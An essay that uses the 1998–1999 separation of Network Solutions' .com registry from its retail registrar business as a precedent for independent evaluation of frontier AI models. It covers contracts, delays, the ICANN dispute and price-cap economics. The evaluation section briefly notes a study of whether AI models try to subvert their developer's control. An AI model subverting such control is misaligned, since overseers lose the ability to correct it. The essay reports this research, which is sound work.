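# Registry and registrar separation in the domain name system as a precedent for independent evaluation of frontier AI models

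## The domain name market, model evaluation and how the two compare

The domain name system translates memorable names, such as example.com, into the numbers that computers use to find one another on the internet. A registry keeps the one authoritative database of names under an ending such as .com (a "top-level domain"), and a registrar sells names to the public and enters them in that database. Until 1999 one American company, Network Solutions, Inc. (NSI), did both jobs for .com, .net and .org. The US Department of Commerce made NSI open the database to competing registrars, and later contracts separated the two businesses further.

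The companies that build the most capable AI models seem to be in a similar position. They control the models and run their own safety tests on them, and outside organisations need their permission to test the models in any depth. Whether the domain name remedy would work for AI depends on how closely the two arrangements match, and some parts match badly.

### One .com name, from buyer to name server

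Suppose a baker wants a web address ending in .com. In the trade's vocabulary she is the registrant, and she never deals with the registry at all. According to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), she buys from one of more than two thousand accredited registrars, or from a reseller under contract to one, and her agreement with the registrar governs what she pays and how she renews or transfers the name. (ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the nonprofit that coordinates the system and accredits the registrars.)

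The registrar checks that nobody else holds the name, then sends the name's details to the registry. The registry for .com is Verisign, which bought NSI in 2000. The registry adds the name to its zone file, a text file that pairs each name with the records other computers need to find it. The name servers, which answer lookups from the rest of the internet, then pick up the new entry. According to CENTR, the association of Europe's national registries, the name is then live.

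The baker pays the price her registrar sets, and the registrar pays Verisign a wholesale fee for each name each year. In 2026 Verisign announced that the .com fee would rise from $10.26 to $10.97. Its .com and .net databases held 176.1 million names at the end of March that year. Registrars compete for customers like the baker, but nobody competes with Verisign to run the .com list, because two independent lists could give the same name to different people. The baker can switch registrars and keep her address, but she can't leave the registry without giving it up. The database is therefore a bottleneck, meaning something that only one firm controls and that others must use to do their work.

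### How Network Solutions came to hold both levels

NSI got this position through a government award, not by competing for customers. In 1992 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US research agency that then paid for the civilian side of the internet, invited proposals for running its information services. It split the work among AT&T (directories), General Atomics (user information) and NSI (registration). The NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1993) covered NSI's costs plus a fixed fee and ran from January 1993 to 30 September 1998. NSI could not charge users without the NSF's express approval. The agreement did not separate keeping the database from selling entries in it, and had no reason to, since nobody was selling entries at the time.

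NSI took over a database of 7,500 names. The National Science Foundation's *The Internet Grows Up* (1995) reports that people were registering 400 new names a month in the spring of 1993. By October 1994 the figure was 2,000 a month. Almost all of the demand was now commercial, and the foundation, a science agency, did not want to keep paying for it. Its *Amendment 4 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1995) therefore let NSI charge $50 a year per name, with the first two years payable together. NSI kept 70 percent of the fees, and the other 30 percent went into a fund for the internet's "intellectual infrastructure".

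By March 1998 the fund had collected more than $45.5 million and paid out none of it. That month the National Science Foundation announced in *NSF and NSI End Internet Intellectual Infrastructure Fund Portion* (1998) that payments into the fund would stop and the fee would fall to $35 a year. This set the prices that competitors later attacked, $70 for the first two years and $35 for each year's renewal. The cut cost NSI nothing, because it had been keeping 70 percent of the old $50 fee, which is also $35.

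There were more than 2 million domain names by September 1998, according to the National Science Foundation's *Domain Name Cooperative Agreement Transferred to Department of Commerce* (1998). If every holder paid, fees came to roughly $70 million a year, under an agreement whose cover page had put the cost of the whole term at $4.2 million. A clerical contract had become a monopoly that sold registrations directly to the public. The same notice recorded that oversight of the agreement had passed to the Commerce Department, which is why Commerce, rather than the foundation, negotiated with NSI.

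The Commerce Department had already set out its aims that June, when its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the policy statement *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the White Paper. NTIA reported "widespread dissatisfaction about the absence of competition in domain name registration" and named four principles for a new system: stability, competition, private bottom-up coordination and representation. Stability was to come first. A new private, not-for-profit corporation would take over policy from the government, and ICANN soon filled that role.

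The White Paper treated competition among registrars differently from competition among registries. Almost no one who commented on the earlier draft objected to competing registrars, but commenters disagreed about competing registries. Some thought top-level domains were natural monopolies, or that customers would be locked in because they could not move a name between registries. Others expected competition to discipline registries anyway. NTIA leaned towards competition but left the decision to the new corporation.

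NTIA expected NSI to make commitments on pricing and on equal access, meaning that outside registrars would get the same terms as NSI's own. It also expected NSI to accept the new corporation's authority over policy and to make its databases, software and expertise available. Many commenters had warned that competition could not be fair while NSI kept .com, .net and .org, but NTIA did not ask NSI to sell either business. The White Paper could not have compelled a sale, because it was a policy statement without the force of law, and NSI still had to agree to terms. NSI agreed that October, in an amendment to the 1993 agreement that obliged it to admit competing registrars.

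### What a frontier model is, and who checks it

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which a company produces by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy, alter or inspect the model. Most leading companies keep their weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet.

"Frontier" refers to the most capable of these models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the class without changing, as better ones are released. The paper defines a developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do.

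People in the field use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference affects what an outsider needs to see. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation running it. They define verification more narrowly, as confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They define an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A model could do well on every test of dangerous behaviour while its developer guarded the weights so poorly that a thief could take them. A competent audit should catch that weakness, which testing the model would miss.

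METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, both tests models and reviews developers' reasoning about risk. In September 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the reasoning in the section of an Anthropic risk report on the dangers of models automating research and development. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessment mainly as model testing, meaning evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine how a company uses its models internally, protects them and makes safety decisions. They grade audits on four levels of assurance and put the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the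 company, which they consider not yet feasible.

Developers' own staff do much of the testing of their models. Brundage and colleagues see this as a structural conflict of interest because the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe to release, and its safety team can be pressured to narrow the tests or sign off early. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

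Private evaluators have recently begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and it named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Registrars had no comparable duty to check the work of NSI's retail arm in order to sell domain names.

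### Functional, legal and ownership separation

"Separating" two businesses can mean quite different things, and the domain name contracts happen to supply an example of each.

Functional separation keeps both businesses in one company but gives them separate staff, accounts and information. CRA International's *Revisiting Vertical Separation of Registries and Registrars* (2008), a study by economic consultants for ICANN, gives the 1999 rules as an example. Under those rules, NSI still owned both its registry and its registrar but had to keep an operational firewall between them. ICANN explained in its *Testbed Registrar Announcement* (1999) that the government was letting NSI keep both roles to promote "a smooth and stable transition to competition".

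Legal separation puts the two businesses into different legal entities, which may still share an owner. CRA International reads the 2001 agreement for .com as requiring only this. Separate companies keep separate books, so an outsider can more easily spot a subsidy from one to the other, but a shared owner still collects the profits of both.

Under ownership separation, a registry and a registrar have no common owner or controller above a set threshold. The 2005 agreement for .net barred the registry operator from controlling any accredited registrar or owning more than 15 percent of one. Such a rule leaves the registry with little motive to favour one registrar over another, whereas a firewall only limits its opportunity to do so.

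The same scale applies fairly well to AI evaluation. An in-house evaluation team with its own budget and direct line to the board would be functionally separate. A testing subsidiary would be legally separate. METR and Apollo are outside organizations, as ownership separation requires. Anthropic's requirements include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The 15 percent rule instead limited the stake that the bottleneck's owner could hold in the outside firm. A full rule for evaluators would need to restrict both evaluators' stakes in developers and developers' stakes in evaluators.

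### The roles side by side

| Role | Domain names, 1999 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the bottleneck | NSI as registry, with the .com database | The developer, with the model's weights and internal records |
| The same company's own arm | NSI's retail business | The in-house evaluation team |
| Outsiders who need access | Competing registrars, such as register.com | Outside evaluators, such as METR |
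| Accredits the outsiders | ICANN | An accrediting body, so far mostly a proposal |
| Can require the owner to open up | US Commerce Department | A government |

The main mismatch, which the middle of the table does not show, is that a registrar sells the registry's product while an evaluator judges the developer's. During the trial phase of 1999, every name that register.com sold earned NSI's registry $9 a year, so the registry gained when outside registrars did their job well, even as NSI's retail arm lost customers to them. A developer has no such income to offset its losses if an evaluator does the job well and finds a reason to delay a profitable release, as may happen.

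The motive for restricting access also differs. NSI's retail arm and register.com competed for the same customers, which gave NSI a reason to hinder register.com. An in-house evaluation team has no customers to lose to METR. If a developer denies an evaluator access to something, the more likely reasons are trade secrets, cost, security or worry about the result, and a rule designed to keep competition fair is not aimed at any of these. Equal access may still be a useful standard for judging whether outsiders see what the in-house team sees, but the argument for requiring it cannot rest on competition between sellers.

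The literal counterpart of a registrar is a cloud company that sells access to another company's model. Through its Bedrock service, for example, Amazon manages the customer's account and billing, while Anthropic supplies the Claude models. Anthropic also sells Claude directly, so it competes with a firm that it supplies, much as NSI did after 1999. Applied literally, the 1998 remedy would require developers to serve cloud companies on the same terms as their own sales departments. That might affect prices, but it would not help anyone judge whether a model was safe. Brundage and colleagues exclude firms that only deploy other companies' models from their auditing scheme, reasoning that developers control a system's basic capabilities and behaviour.

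One registry served .com, whereas several developers sell frontier models, so a business that finds one model too expensive can buy another. That weakens any claim that a developer is a bottleneck for customers. For the purpose of evaluation, however, each developer is still a monopolist over its own system, because an evaluator cannot learn what Claude does by testing an OpenAI model.

The accreditation row has the least in it. Brundage and colleagues propose both a programme to accredit auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has gone furthest in law, with a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five private verification organisations.

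No published work seems to compare registrars with AI evaluators in this way, so the comparison should be given only as much weight as the individual parallels support. Existing work compares ICANN as an institution with possible institutions for AI. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, discusses whether ICANN should be a model for AI governance in a piece for the Agent Community, a group that wants to run a .agent registry, and calls her reaction "complicated". An exchange on the internet policy site CircleID, which includes *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, concerns whether ICANN's way of giving many interest groups a voice really protects it from capture by companies or states. That exchange is about who governs ICANN and hardly discusses the terms on which a registry must deal with registrars.

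## What the 1998 amendment required and how the market was opened

*Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (ICANN, 1998) opened .com, .net and .org to competing registrars and took effect on 7 October 1998. NSI's government contract had reached the end of its original term a week earlier. The amendment extended it to 30 September 2000, so NSI kept its position for two more years while taking on new duties.

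### What NSI had to do

The central clause required NSI to develop, "either directly or by contract", a protocol and software that would let many registrars enter names in its registry. This became the Shared Registration System (SRS), which had to authenticate registrars' requests and keep them secure. It also had to let customers change registrars without changing their domain names. Otherwise new registrars could have competed only for new names, and NSI would have kept its existing customers.

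NSI agreed to deliver the specifications by 1 November 1998. By 1 December it was to set up an advisory group of at most ten people, who would comment on the design and take part in testing. Three phases followed:

- Phase 1, by 31 March 1999: a test in which five accredited registrars would sell real names.
- Phase 2, by 1 June 1999: the system available to accredited registrars generally, once they had a licence from NSI.
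- Phase 3, by 1 October 1999: NSI's own systems rebuilt, so that every accredited registrar, including NSI's retail arm, had equivalent access to the registry.

Equal access was the last step in this timetable, so the first competitors would sell names for six months before NSI had to finish giving them the same access as its own sales operation.

Registrars could use the system only under licence from NSI. The licence terms had to be reasonable and designed to promote competition, and they needed the government's approval. The government could not withhold approval unreasonably, so it could reject a bad licence but could not keep refusing until it got an ideal one. The amendment left the wholesale price to a later amendment.

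Two clauses dealt with contracts that might have kept competitors out of the retail market. For 18 months from the start of Phase 1, NSI had to release any customer whose contract was exclusive, explicitly or in effect, once the customer had paid what it owed. NSI also could not sign any new agreement that limited another firm's ability to act as a registrar or run a registry. That ban lasted until the end of the same 18 months but began on 7 October 1998, months before the test, presumably because NSI could otherwise have used the interval to sign up likely rivals.

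NSI also had 30 days to give the government a copy of all the software and data it had produced under the contract through September 1998, and another month to provide the documentation. A replacement registry would have needed these, so the clause made a change of operator at least conceivable.

Finally, NSI promised to recognise "NewCo", the amendment's placeholder name for the private corporation the White Paper had called for. The government had not yet recognised ICANN. NSI accepted that NewCo would have authority to carry out the White Paper's policies, and agreed to sign a contract with it. If NewCo needed technical information for its work and agreed to keep it confidential, NSI could not withhold it on intellectual property grounds.

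### What the amendment left out

One clause, headed "Separation of Registry/Registrar Services", imposed two duties on NSI rather than ordering its break-up. NSI had to certify every six months that it was giving all accredited registrars equal access, and by 1 February 1999 it had to adopt safeguards against using registry money to help its retail arm at other registrars' expense.

The amendment did not require NSI to sell its retail business or move it into a separate company. The drafters clearly expected NSI to stay in retail, since the timetable lists "NSI acting as registrar" among the firms that would use the shared system. Another clause preserved NSI's right to act as registry or registrar in most other top-level domains. This was a weak form of functional separation, because the amendment did not require separate staff or offices and the financial safeguards still had to be designed.

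### The test phase, April to November 1999

The first delay came on 12 March 1999, before the test had started, when Amendment 12 moved the start of the test to 26 April and the general opening to 25 June. The amendment also reset the deadline for creating the advisory group to 28 December 1998, which had passed more than ten weeks earlier.

ICANN named the five test registrars on 21 April: America Online, CORE (the Internet Council of Registrars), France Telecom's Oléane, Melbourne IT and register.com (announcement reposted by the French national registry AFNIC, 1999). Competitive registration began in June (ICANN, 1999). On 25 June, the day the test should have ended, register.com was still the only one of the five online, according to InternetNews' *Network Solutions Contract Deadline Looms*.

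The Commerce Department and NSI then postponed the general opening four times, through Amendments 14 in June, 15 in July, 16 in August and 17 in the autumn. The paperwork tended to come late. NTIA's *Domain Names*, a dated list of the amendments, puts Amendment 17 on 5 October, after the 30 September deadline the amendment set.

| When the parties agreed | New date for the general opening | Reason or occasion |
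|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 1 June 1999 | Original timetable |
| March 1999 | 25 June | None stated in the amendment |
| June 1999 | 16 July | More testing |
| July 1999 | 6 August | Testing with several registrars at once |
| August 1999 | 10 September | The same, with more registrars taking part |
| Mid-September 1999 | 30 September | Time to settle the remaining terms |
| Late September 1999 | 5 November | Public comment on a draft settlement |
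| November 1999 | 30 November | Old and new licences both valid in the meantime |

In practice the market opened because the test expanded, well before anyone declared Phase 2 under way. The test was planned for 60 days but lasted seven months, and by August it was no longer limited to the original five registrars. The Los Angeles Times' *Test Phase to Continue on Expanded Registrars for Web Domain Names* reported 57 accredited companies waiting to compete with NSI, and from 6 August any accredited registrar that signed the test licence could join. According to NTIA's *Fact Sheet* (1999), as of 28 September ICANN had accredited 76 registrars, of which 29 had obtained the software, 13 were certified to begin operating, and 11 were registering names.

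Officials at NSI and ICANN explained the early delay differently. NSI's chief technology officer, David Holtzman, said in InternetNews' *Domain Name Game Goes Into Extra Innings* that a newly accredited registrar needed at least 60 to 90 days to build and test its end of the system. ICANN's acting president, Mike Roberts, blamed the system, telling InternetNews that it had not worked to specification and that registrars had trouble connecting to it.

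Both were probably right. By Holtzman's figures, a registrar that started work on 21 April would have been ready between 20 June and 20 July at best, and the test was due to finish on 25 June. Even a flawless system would have left the five companies almost no time to sell anything. But the Department of Commerce (1999), in a letter of 8 July to Tom Bliley, who chaired the House Commerce Committee, also attributed part of the delay to "implementation glitches" and design problems. By then three of the five were registering names, only one of them for more than a week.

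Technical problems explain less of the delay after mid-July, when all five registrars had technical certification (Tech Monitor, 1999). The remaining dispute was mostly about terms. The department's general counsel, Andrew Pincus, spoke of "significant issues yet to be resolved" in NTIA's *U.S. Commerce Department, Network Solutions Agree to Add New Registrars* (1999), which announced the August extension. Computerworld's *Domain name tests extended again* reported that the September extension was meant to give the department and NSI time to resolve their differences over how the system would operate. Holidays also slowed the talks. The reporter Nick Patience wrote that they were believed to have restarted only about ten days earlier, because so many of those involved had been away in late August.

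InternetNews observed in June that the delay prolonged NSI's monopoly and gave the company more time to lobby Congress against ICANN's authority. NSI therefore had a motive to stall, but none of these accounts shows that it did so on purpose.

### NSI built the system its rivals had to use

Amendment 11 allowed NSI to hire someone else to build the SRS, but NSI built it itself and then licensed it to companies that would compete with its own retail business. Outsiders had little influence on the design. NSI's specifications were due a month before the advisory group was due to be formed, and the group could only comment. NewCo was to choose the group's members, and the government did not recognise ICANN as NewCo until 25 November 1998, more than three weeks after the specifications were due.

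NSI had always sold an initial two-year registration, and the finished SRS required every registrar to do the same. Competitors could undercut NSI on price but could not offer a one-year initial registration.

Switching was a more serious problem. The Department of Commerce gave the example of a customer who changed registrars six months into a two-year registration. She lost the remaining 18 months, and a new two-year fee was due. The system let her keep her domain name, as Amendment 11 required, but the amendment did not regulate what the switch could cost her. NSI's database held more than five million registrations by then, nearly all of them its own customers', so a penalty on switching protected NSI far more than anyone else.

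The test licence, attached to Amendment 13 in April 1999, required a registrar to pay NSI a one-time fee of $10,000 and arrange a $100,000 performance bond, which NSI could draw on if the registrar broke the agreement. Foreign registrars and those with unusual business models had difficulty with the bond. NSI could also suspend a registrar's access "in its sole discretion" in an emergency or if the system's performance fell badly. NSI told the department that after the test it would have enough staff to add only five registrars a month. At that rate, the last of the 52 companies waiting in early July would have waited more than ten months.

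This may not have been deliberate, since a company that has always sold two-year registrations will tend to build its system around them. But because the government reviewed the system after NSI had built it, the department had to negotiate each correction while customers were already using the system, and the original design stayed in place during the negotiations.

A similar problem could arise in AI evaluation if a developer builds the tools that outside evaluators use to reach its model. Even with the same access as the in-house team, the outsiders might be limited to the tests that team had in mind when it designed the tools. Amendment 11 suggests that outsiders should have a say in the specifications before the developer starts building, and that someone other than the developer should decide when the system works.

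### NSI's refusal to recognise ICANN

While the software was being repaired, NSI was refusing to accept ICANN as the NewCo described in Amendment 11. Every newcomer had to sign ICANN's accreditation agreement before it could sell a .com name. NSI had not signed one and went on selling names under its government contract, so newcomers had to follow rules that did not bind it.

NSI argued that the government had not really recognised ICANN and would not do so until it gave ICANN authority over the root, the list computers use to find .com and every other top-level domain. NSI ran the main root server under the government's direction. The Department of Commerce found "no merit" in NSI's argument. It had signed a memorandum of understanding with ICANN in November 1998, and on 26 February 1999 it had written to NSI to confirm the recognition. The White Paper had also envisaged a gradual handover,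 and NSI had agreed in Amendment 11 to keep running the root server until it received other instructions. The department's position seems much stronger than NSI's.

NSI's other complaints had more substance. It wanted accreditation to cover only a registrar's business and financial capacity, and it objected to some terms of ICANN's agreement. Its spokesman, Brian O'Shaughnessy, told InternetNews that signing it would give ICANN "broader authority into the business decisions of Network Solutions". The department partly accepted the concern that ICANN's regulation could gradually expand, and urged ICANN to commit by contract to staying within the White Paper's aims.

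Talks in March 1999 broke down over who would sign contracts with whom. NSI proposed that ICANN sign a contract only with NSI's registry, which would pass ICANN's terms on to the registrars. NSI thought this tidier and less likely to produce conflicting obligations. The department conceded that it might be more orderly, but objected that NSI would stand between ICANN and the registrars and could in effect veto any policy affecting the registrars. ICANN's fees from registrars would presumably have come through NSI as well, giving NSI leverage over ICANN's finances.

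ICANN had little leverage over NSI. At its Berlin meeting in May, the board member George Conrades said that NSI would not be a registrar if it did not sign, but the department told Bliley in July that ICANN had no authority to stop NSI registering names. NSI maintained that once its contract ended it could run .com, .net and .org without government supervision and could stop accepting registrations from competitors. The department believed that it could put the work out to competition instead. The parties settled before the contract ran out, so neither position was tested.

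### The settlement of November 1999

The Commerce Department, ICANN and NSI announced a set of linked agreements on 28 September 1999. ICANN invited public comments and revised the drafts, and its board approved the final versions on 4 November (ICANN, 1999). The parties signed on 10 November. Esther Dyson, then ICANN's interim chair, described the structure as the product of "compromises by all sides" (ICANN, 1999). NSI conceded ICANN's authority. In return, it kept both of its businesses, got three more years on its government contract and could set its own retail prices, which the contract had fixed at $35 a year. It also secured limits on its contributions to ICANN's budget. According to NTIA, NSI promised to approve ICANN's registrar fees provided its own share was no more than $2 million, and any scheme that charged it more than $250,000 in registry fees needed approval from registries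 accounting for two-thirds of those fees.

ICANN's *Amendment 19 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1999) changed the government's contract with NSI. NSI recognised ICANN as NewCo and agreed to sign a registry agreement and an accreditation agreement with it, and to accept names only from accredited registrars. The contract would now run for four years from signing, with a longer term available if NSI sold one of its two businesses. If the Commerce Department withdrew its recognition of ICANN, NSI would immediately owe a parallel set of registry duties directly to the department.

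Amendment 19 also settled a dispute over InterNIC, a government-owned name under which NSI had long provided registration services. Early in 1999, about a month before competition was supposed to begin, NSI had redirected the InterNIC website to its own sales page without permission. The amendment required NSI to hand over the InterNIC addresses within six months and, until then, to run a neutral page listing every accredited registrar.

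The registry agreement between ICANN and NSI covered the wholesale business. NSI would run the three domains for four years under policies that ICANN adopted by consensus. It would give registrars equal access and charge a lower wholesale price from January 2000. When the term ended, ICANN would choose a successor, and NSI could compete for the job. NSI could lose the registry sooner if it broke the agreement and did not correct the breach. In *Amendment 1* to its own memorandum with the government, ICANN agreed not to change the registry agreement or appoint a new registry without the Commerce Department's approval.

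The September 1999 draft partly protected NSI's technical choices. *Analysis of Proposed ICANN Fall 1999 Contracts* (Berkman Center, Harvard, 1999) quotes a clause that made NSI's own SRS specification the performance standard for the registry. ICANN could adopt a different standard by consensus, but NSI would not have to implement it for at least three years.

Under ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (1999), each registrar contracted directly with ICANN, the arrangement NSI had rejected in March. Registrars agreed to follow certain policies that ICANN might adopt later, and ICANN agreed to act openly and not to single out any registrar without good cause. NSI's retail arm had to sign as well. ICANN (1999) describes a transition agreement for bringing that arm's existing business into line with the accreditation rules.

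The last main document, ICANN's *NSI-Registrar License and Agreement* (1999), was the contract between NSI's registry and each registrar. It fixed several faults in the test version. NSI could still suspend access in an emergency, but now had to treat all registrars in a similar position alike, including its own. Registrars could replace the $100,000 bond with a letter of credit or equivalent for the same amount. NSI also promised to change the software by 15 January 2000 so that registrars could sell registrations by the single year and customers who switched registrars would keep their existing term and have a year added to it.

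That last promise bound NSI only to use its "best commercial efforts". The Berkman Center researchers, commenting on the same wording in the draft, compared it to a builder's promise to try to have a house ready by New Year, when the buyer could have asked for a firm date and the cost of lodging if the builder missed it. They also suggested that open development, or at least outside review, might produce a system that people trusted more than one NSI developed in private. NSI then became a little more open. ICANN's *Generic Top-Level Domain (gTLD) Registry Agreements* (1999) notes that NSI supplied a letter with the final agreements, announcing that it would publish the registrars' protocol as an RFC, part of a public series of documents that describe how the internet works. The test licence had required registrars to treat that protocol as NSI's confidential information.

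## Why the bottleneck was separated, and what prices and market shares show

The November 1999 settlement deregulated NSI's retail price and, from January 2000, capped its charge to registrars at $6 a year per name. Buyers now had to rely on competition between registrars to keep the retail price down, and NSI, which supplied all the registrars, also owned the largest of them.

### How a monopolist can evade a price cap

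CRA International's 2008 study for ICANN explains in an appendix why a price cap may not protect buyers when the firm that controls a bottleneck also has a retail business. A regulator caps the price of access to the bottleneck so that the firm can't overcharge for it. But the firm can leave its wholesale price at the cap and stop supplying other retailers. Its own retailer then has the market to itself and can charge a monopoly price, so buyers get little or no benefit from the cap even though the firm has obeyed it.

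The firm can disadvantage rivals while still supplying them. Domain name executives whom the consultants interviewed thought a registry might give its own registrar better technical support or better access to expired names. Such advantages are hard for outsiders to detect.

The cap on wholesale prices creates much of the motive. An uncapped registry can take its profit through the wholesale price, and it benefits from efficient registrars because cheaper retailing sells more names. When the cap is binding, meaning that the registry would charge more if it could, the registry still has profit to collect, and the obvious way to collect it is through the retail price.

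The .com price cap seems to have been binding. By CRA International's figures, Verisign charged the maximum of $6.42 in 2007 and announced a price of $6.86 for 2008, when the ceiling was $6.87. The registries for .org and .info charged $6.15 in 2007, below their ceiling of $6.60.

The usual first remedy is a rule of equal access. CRA International expects such a rule to work badly when outsiders can't easily observe the terms of access, and when retailers need the owner's continuing cooperation. Registrars needed NSI's cooperation because every sale went through software that NSI had written and ran. Ownership separation also removes the registry's motive to favour one registrar, unless that registrar finds a way to pay the registry back.

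### A worked example

A hypothetical market shows how much each part of the remedy contributes. Suppose buyers want 100 − P domain names at a price of P dollars, so each $1 increase loses one sale. Suppose also that running the registry and selling names cost nothing, and that a regulator caps the wholesale price at $6.

If many retailers compete and each pays $6 for a name, any retailer that charges more loses its customers to one that charges less, so the retail price settles at $6. Buyers take 94 names, and the registry earns $6 × 94 = $564.

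If the registry instead owns a retailer and shuts out all the others, the combined firm chooses the P that maximizes P × (100 − P), which is $50. It sells 50 names and earns $2,500, more than four times as much as before. The cap is still in force, but the $6 is now only a transfer between two departments of one company.

Suppose instead that a separate company owns the only retailer. It pays the registry $6 a name, so it maximises (P − 6) × (100 − P). Its most profitable price is $53, halfway between $6 and $100. Buyers take 47 names, so the retailer earns $2,209 and the registry $282. Buyers pay $3 more than they paid the integrated monopolist, and the two firms together earn $9 less than it did. Economists call this a double margin. Each firm adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

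The last two rows of the table remove the cap.

| Wholesale price | Retailers | Retail price | Names sold | Registry's profit | Retailers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 (capped) | Many, competing | $6 | 94 | $564 | $0 |
| $6 (capped) | Only the registry's own | $50 | 50 | $2,500 for both together | |
| $6 (capped) | One, separately owned | $53 | 47 | $282 | $2,209 |
| $50 (no cap) | Many, competing | $50 | 50 | $2,500 | $0 |
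| $50 (no cap) | One, separately owned | $75 | 25 | $1,250 | $625 |

Buyers get a low price only when the registry's wholesale price is capped and retailers compete. If retailers compete but there is no cap, the registry takes the whole monopoly profit and the retailers pass its price on to buyers. If there is a cap but only one retailer, that retailer's owner takes most of the profit.

Ownership matters in this example only through its effect on competition. If the registry kept its retailer but served rivals on equal terms, the rivals would sell at $6 and the registry's own retailer would have to match them. Separating the owners without adding competitors makes buyers slightly worse off.

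CRA International works through a less extreme case, in which integration can either help or harm. The registry's cost is $2 a name and its price is capped at $6. Registrars have costs of $3 and compete the price of their service down to $4, so the buyer pays $10 in all. If the registry charged 30 cents less than its cap, the buyer's price would fall by 3 percent, but the registry's $4 margin would fall by 7.5 percent. The registry would gain only if sales rose by at least 7.5 percent, which is 2.5 times the percentage fall in price. In economic terms, the elasticity of demand must be at least 2.5.

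An integrated firm would earn a $5 margin on the same $10 sale. The same 30 cents would take 6 percent off that margin, so the firm would cut its price at any elasticity above 2. At elasticities between 2 and 2.5, it would therefore charge less than the separated firms. Below 2, it would want to charge more than $10, and to do that it would need to refuse or hinder the independent registrars selling at $10.

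CRA International does not estimate the elasticity for .com. A low figure seems more likely, at least for renewals, because a business that has printed its web address on its vans and invoices won't abandon it over 30 cents. Verisign's practice of charging the maximum is consistent with a low figure but can't confirm it, because on the example's costs a separate registry would price at the cap whether the elasticity was 1 or 2.4. Integration would be harmful in one of those cases and helpful in the other.

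### The argument for leaving the firms together

Salop and Wright (2010), two academics who advised ICANN, put more weight on the benefits of integration in *Registry-Registrar Separation*. They argue that common ownership often lowers prices and improves service, and that it can help a struggling registry get started. For example, a new domain ending may have trouble persuading registrars to stock it, but a registry that owns a registrar has at least one seller. Salop and Wright think harm is likely mainly where a firm has market power, the ability to hold its price above the competitive level. They would therefore let most firms integrate and refer deals by firms with large market shares to the competition authorities.

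They also point out that separation doesn't remove market power. A registry that owns no registrar can still overcharge every registrar, as the fourth row of the table shows.

Salop and Wright partly agree with CRA International. They would accept a flat ban only where a firm has a high market share and is also under a price cap, which describes Verisign's .com business. CRA International wanted to keep separation for price-capped registries and relax it gradually for others. Neither study measured Verisign's market power. Salop and Wright invited Verisign and GoDaddy, the largest registrar, to be interviewed, but both declined.

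Evidence from other industries is also inconclusive. CRA International's main example of successful separation is the American telephone system. In 1984 a court settlement separated the local networks, which were the bottleneck, from the long-distance business. Long-distance rates fell by an average of 40 percent over the next five years. But the local networks also came under price caps and equal access rules, so the whole fall can't be attributed to separation. Canada required equal access but let its local phone companies keep selling long-distance calls. The economists Robert Crandall and Thomas Hazlett, whose work CRA International cites, suggest that effective competition developed faster there than in the United States.

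British railways are a warning against separation. Russell Pittman, another economist whom CRA International cites, blames the separate ownership of tracks and trains for making efficient investment in the network impossible. The domain name business was probably easier to divide than a railway, because registrars and registries exchange short standard messages and have little equipment to plan together.

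### Prices and market shares after 1999

In April 2001, less than two years after the first competitor began selling .com names, ICANN (2001) reported to the Commerce Department on the new market. It had accredited about 180 registrars, of which about 90 were operating. ICANN estimated that the average price of a one-year registration from the competing registrars had fallen to under $15. Before competition, the only offer had been $70 for two years. NSI, which by then belonged to VeriSign, still held about half of all registrations in .com, .net and .org, but fewer than 40 percent of new ones.

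The share of new registrations is the better measure of how well rivals were competing. Someone registering a first domain name could choose any registrar, but NSI's existing customers had to go to the trouble of switching, and at first they lost money by doing so.

Network Solutions (NSI) kept losing share. CRA International calculated from registry reports that in February 2008 NSI had 7 percent of names in the main non-country domains, while GoDaddy led with 27 percent. There were 872 accredited registrars. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, was 952, a low figure that indicates no single seller dominated the market.

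NSI lost half the market before VeriSign sold the retail business in October 2003, while one company still owned both the registry and the largest registrar. This timing helps to show that the cap, the equal access rule and the internal firewall were enough to let rivals in. In the worked example, too, competitors bring the price down whoever owns the registry's retailer.

It is harder to say how much the cap and competition each lowered prices, because each needed the other to work. Of a retail price just under $15, the registry took $6 and the registrar kept less than $9. NSI could have gone on charging $35 or more if it had faced no competing registrars. With no cap on its wholesale price, the registry could have raised that price as registrars cut their margins, and buyers might have noticed little change.

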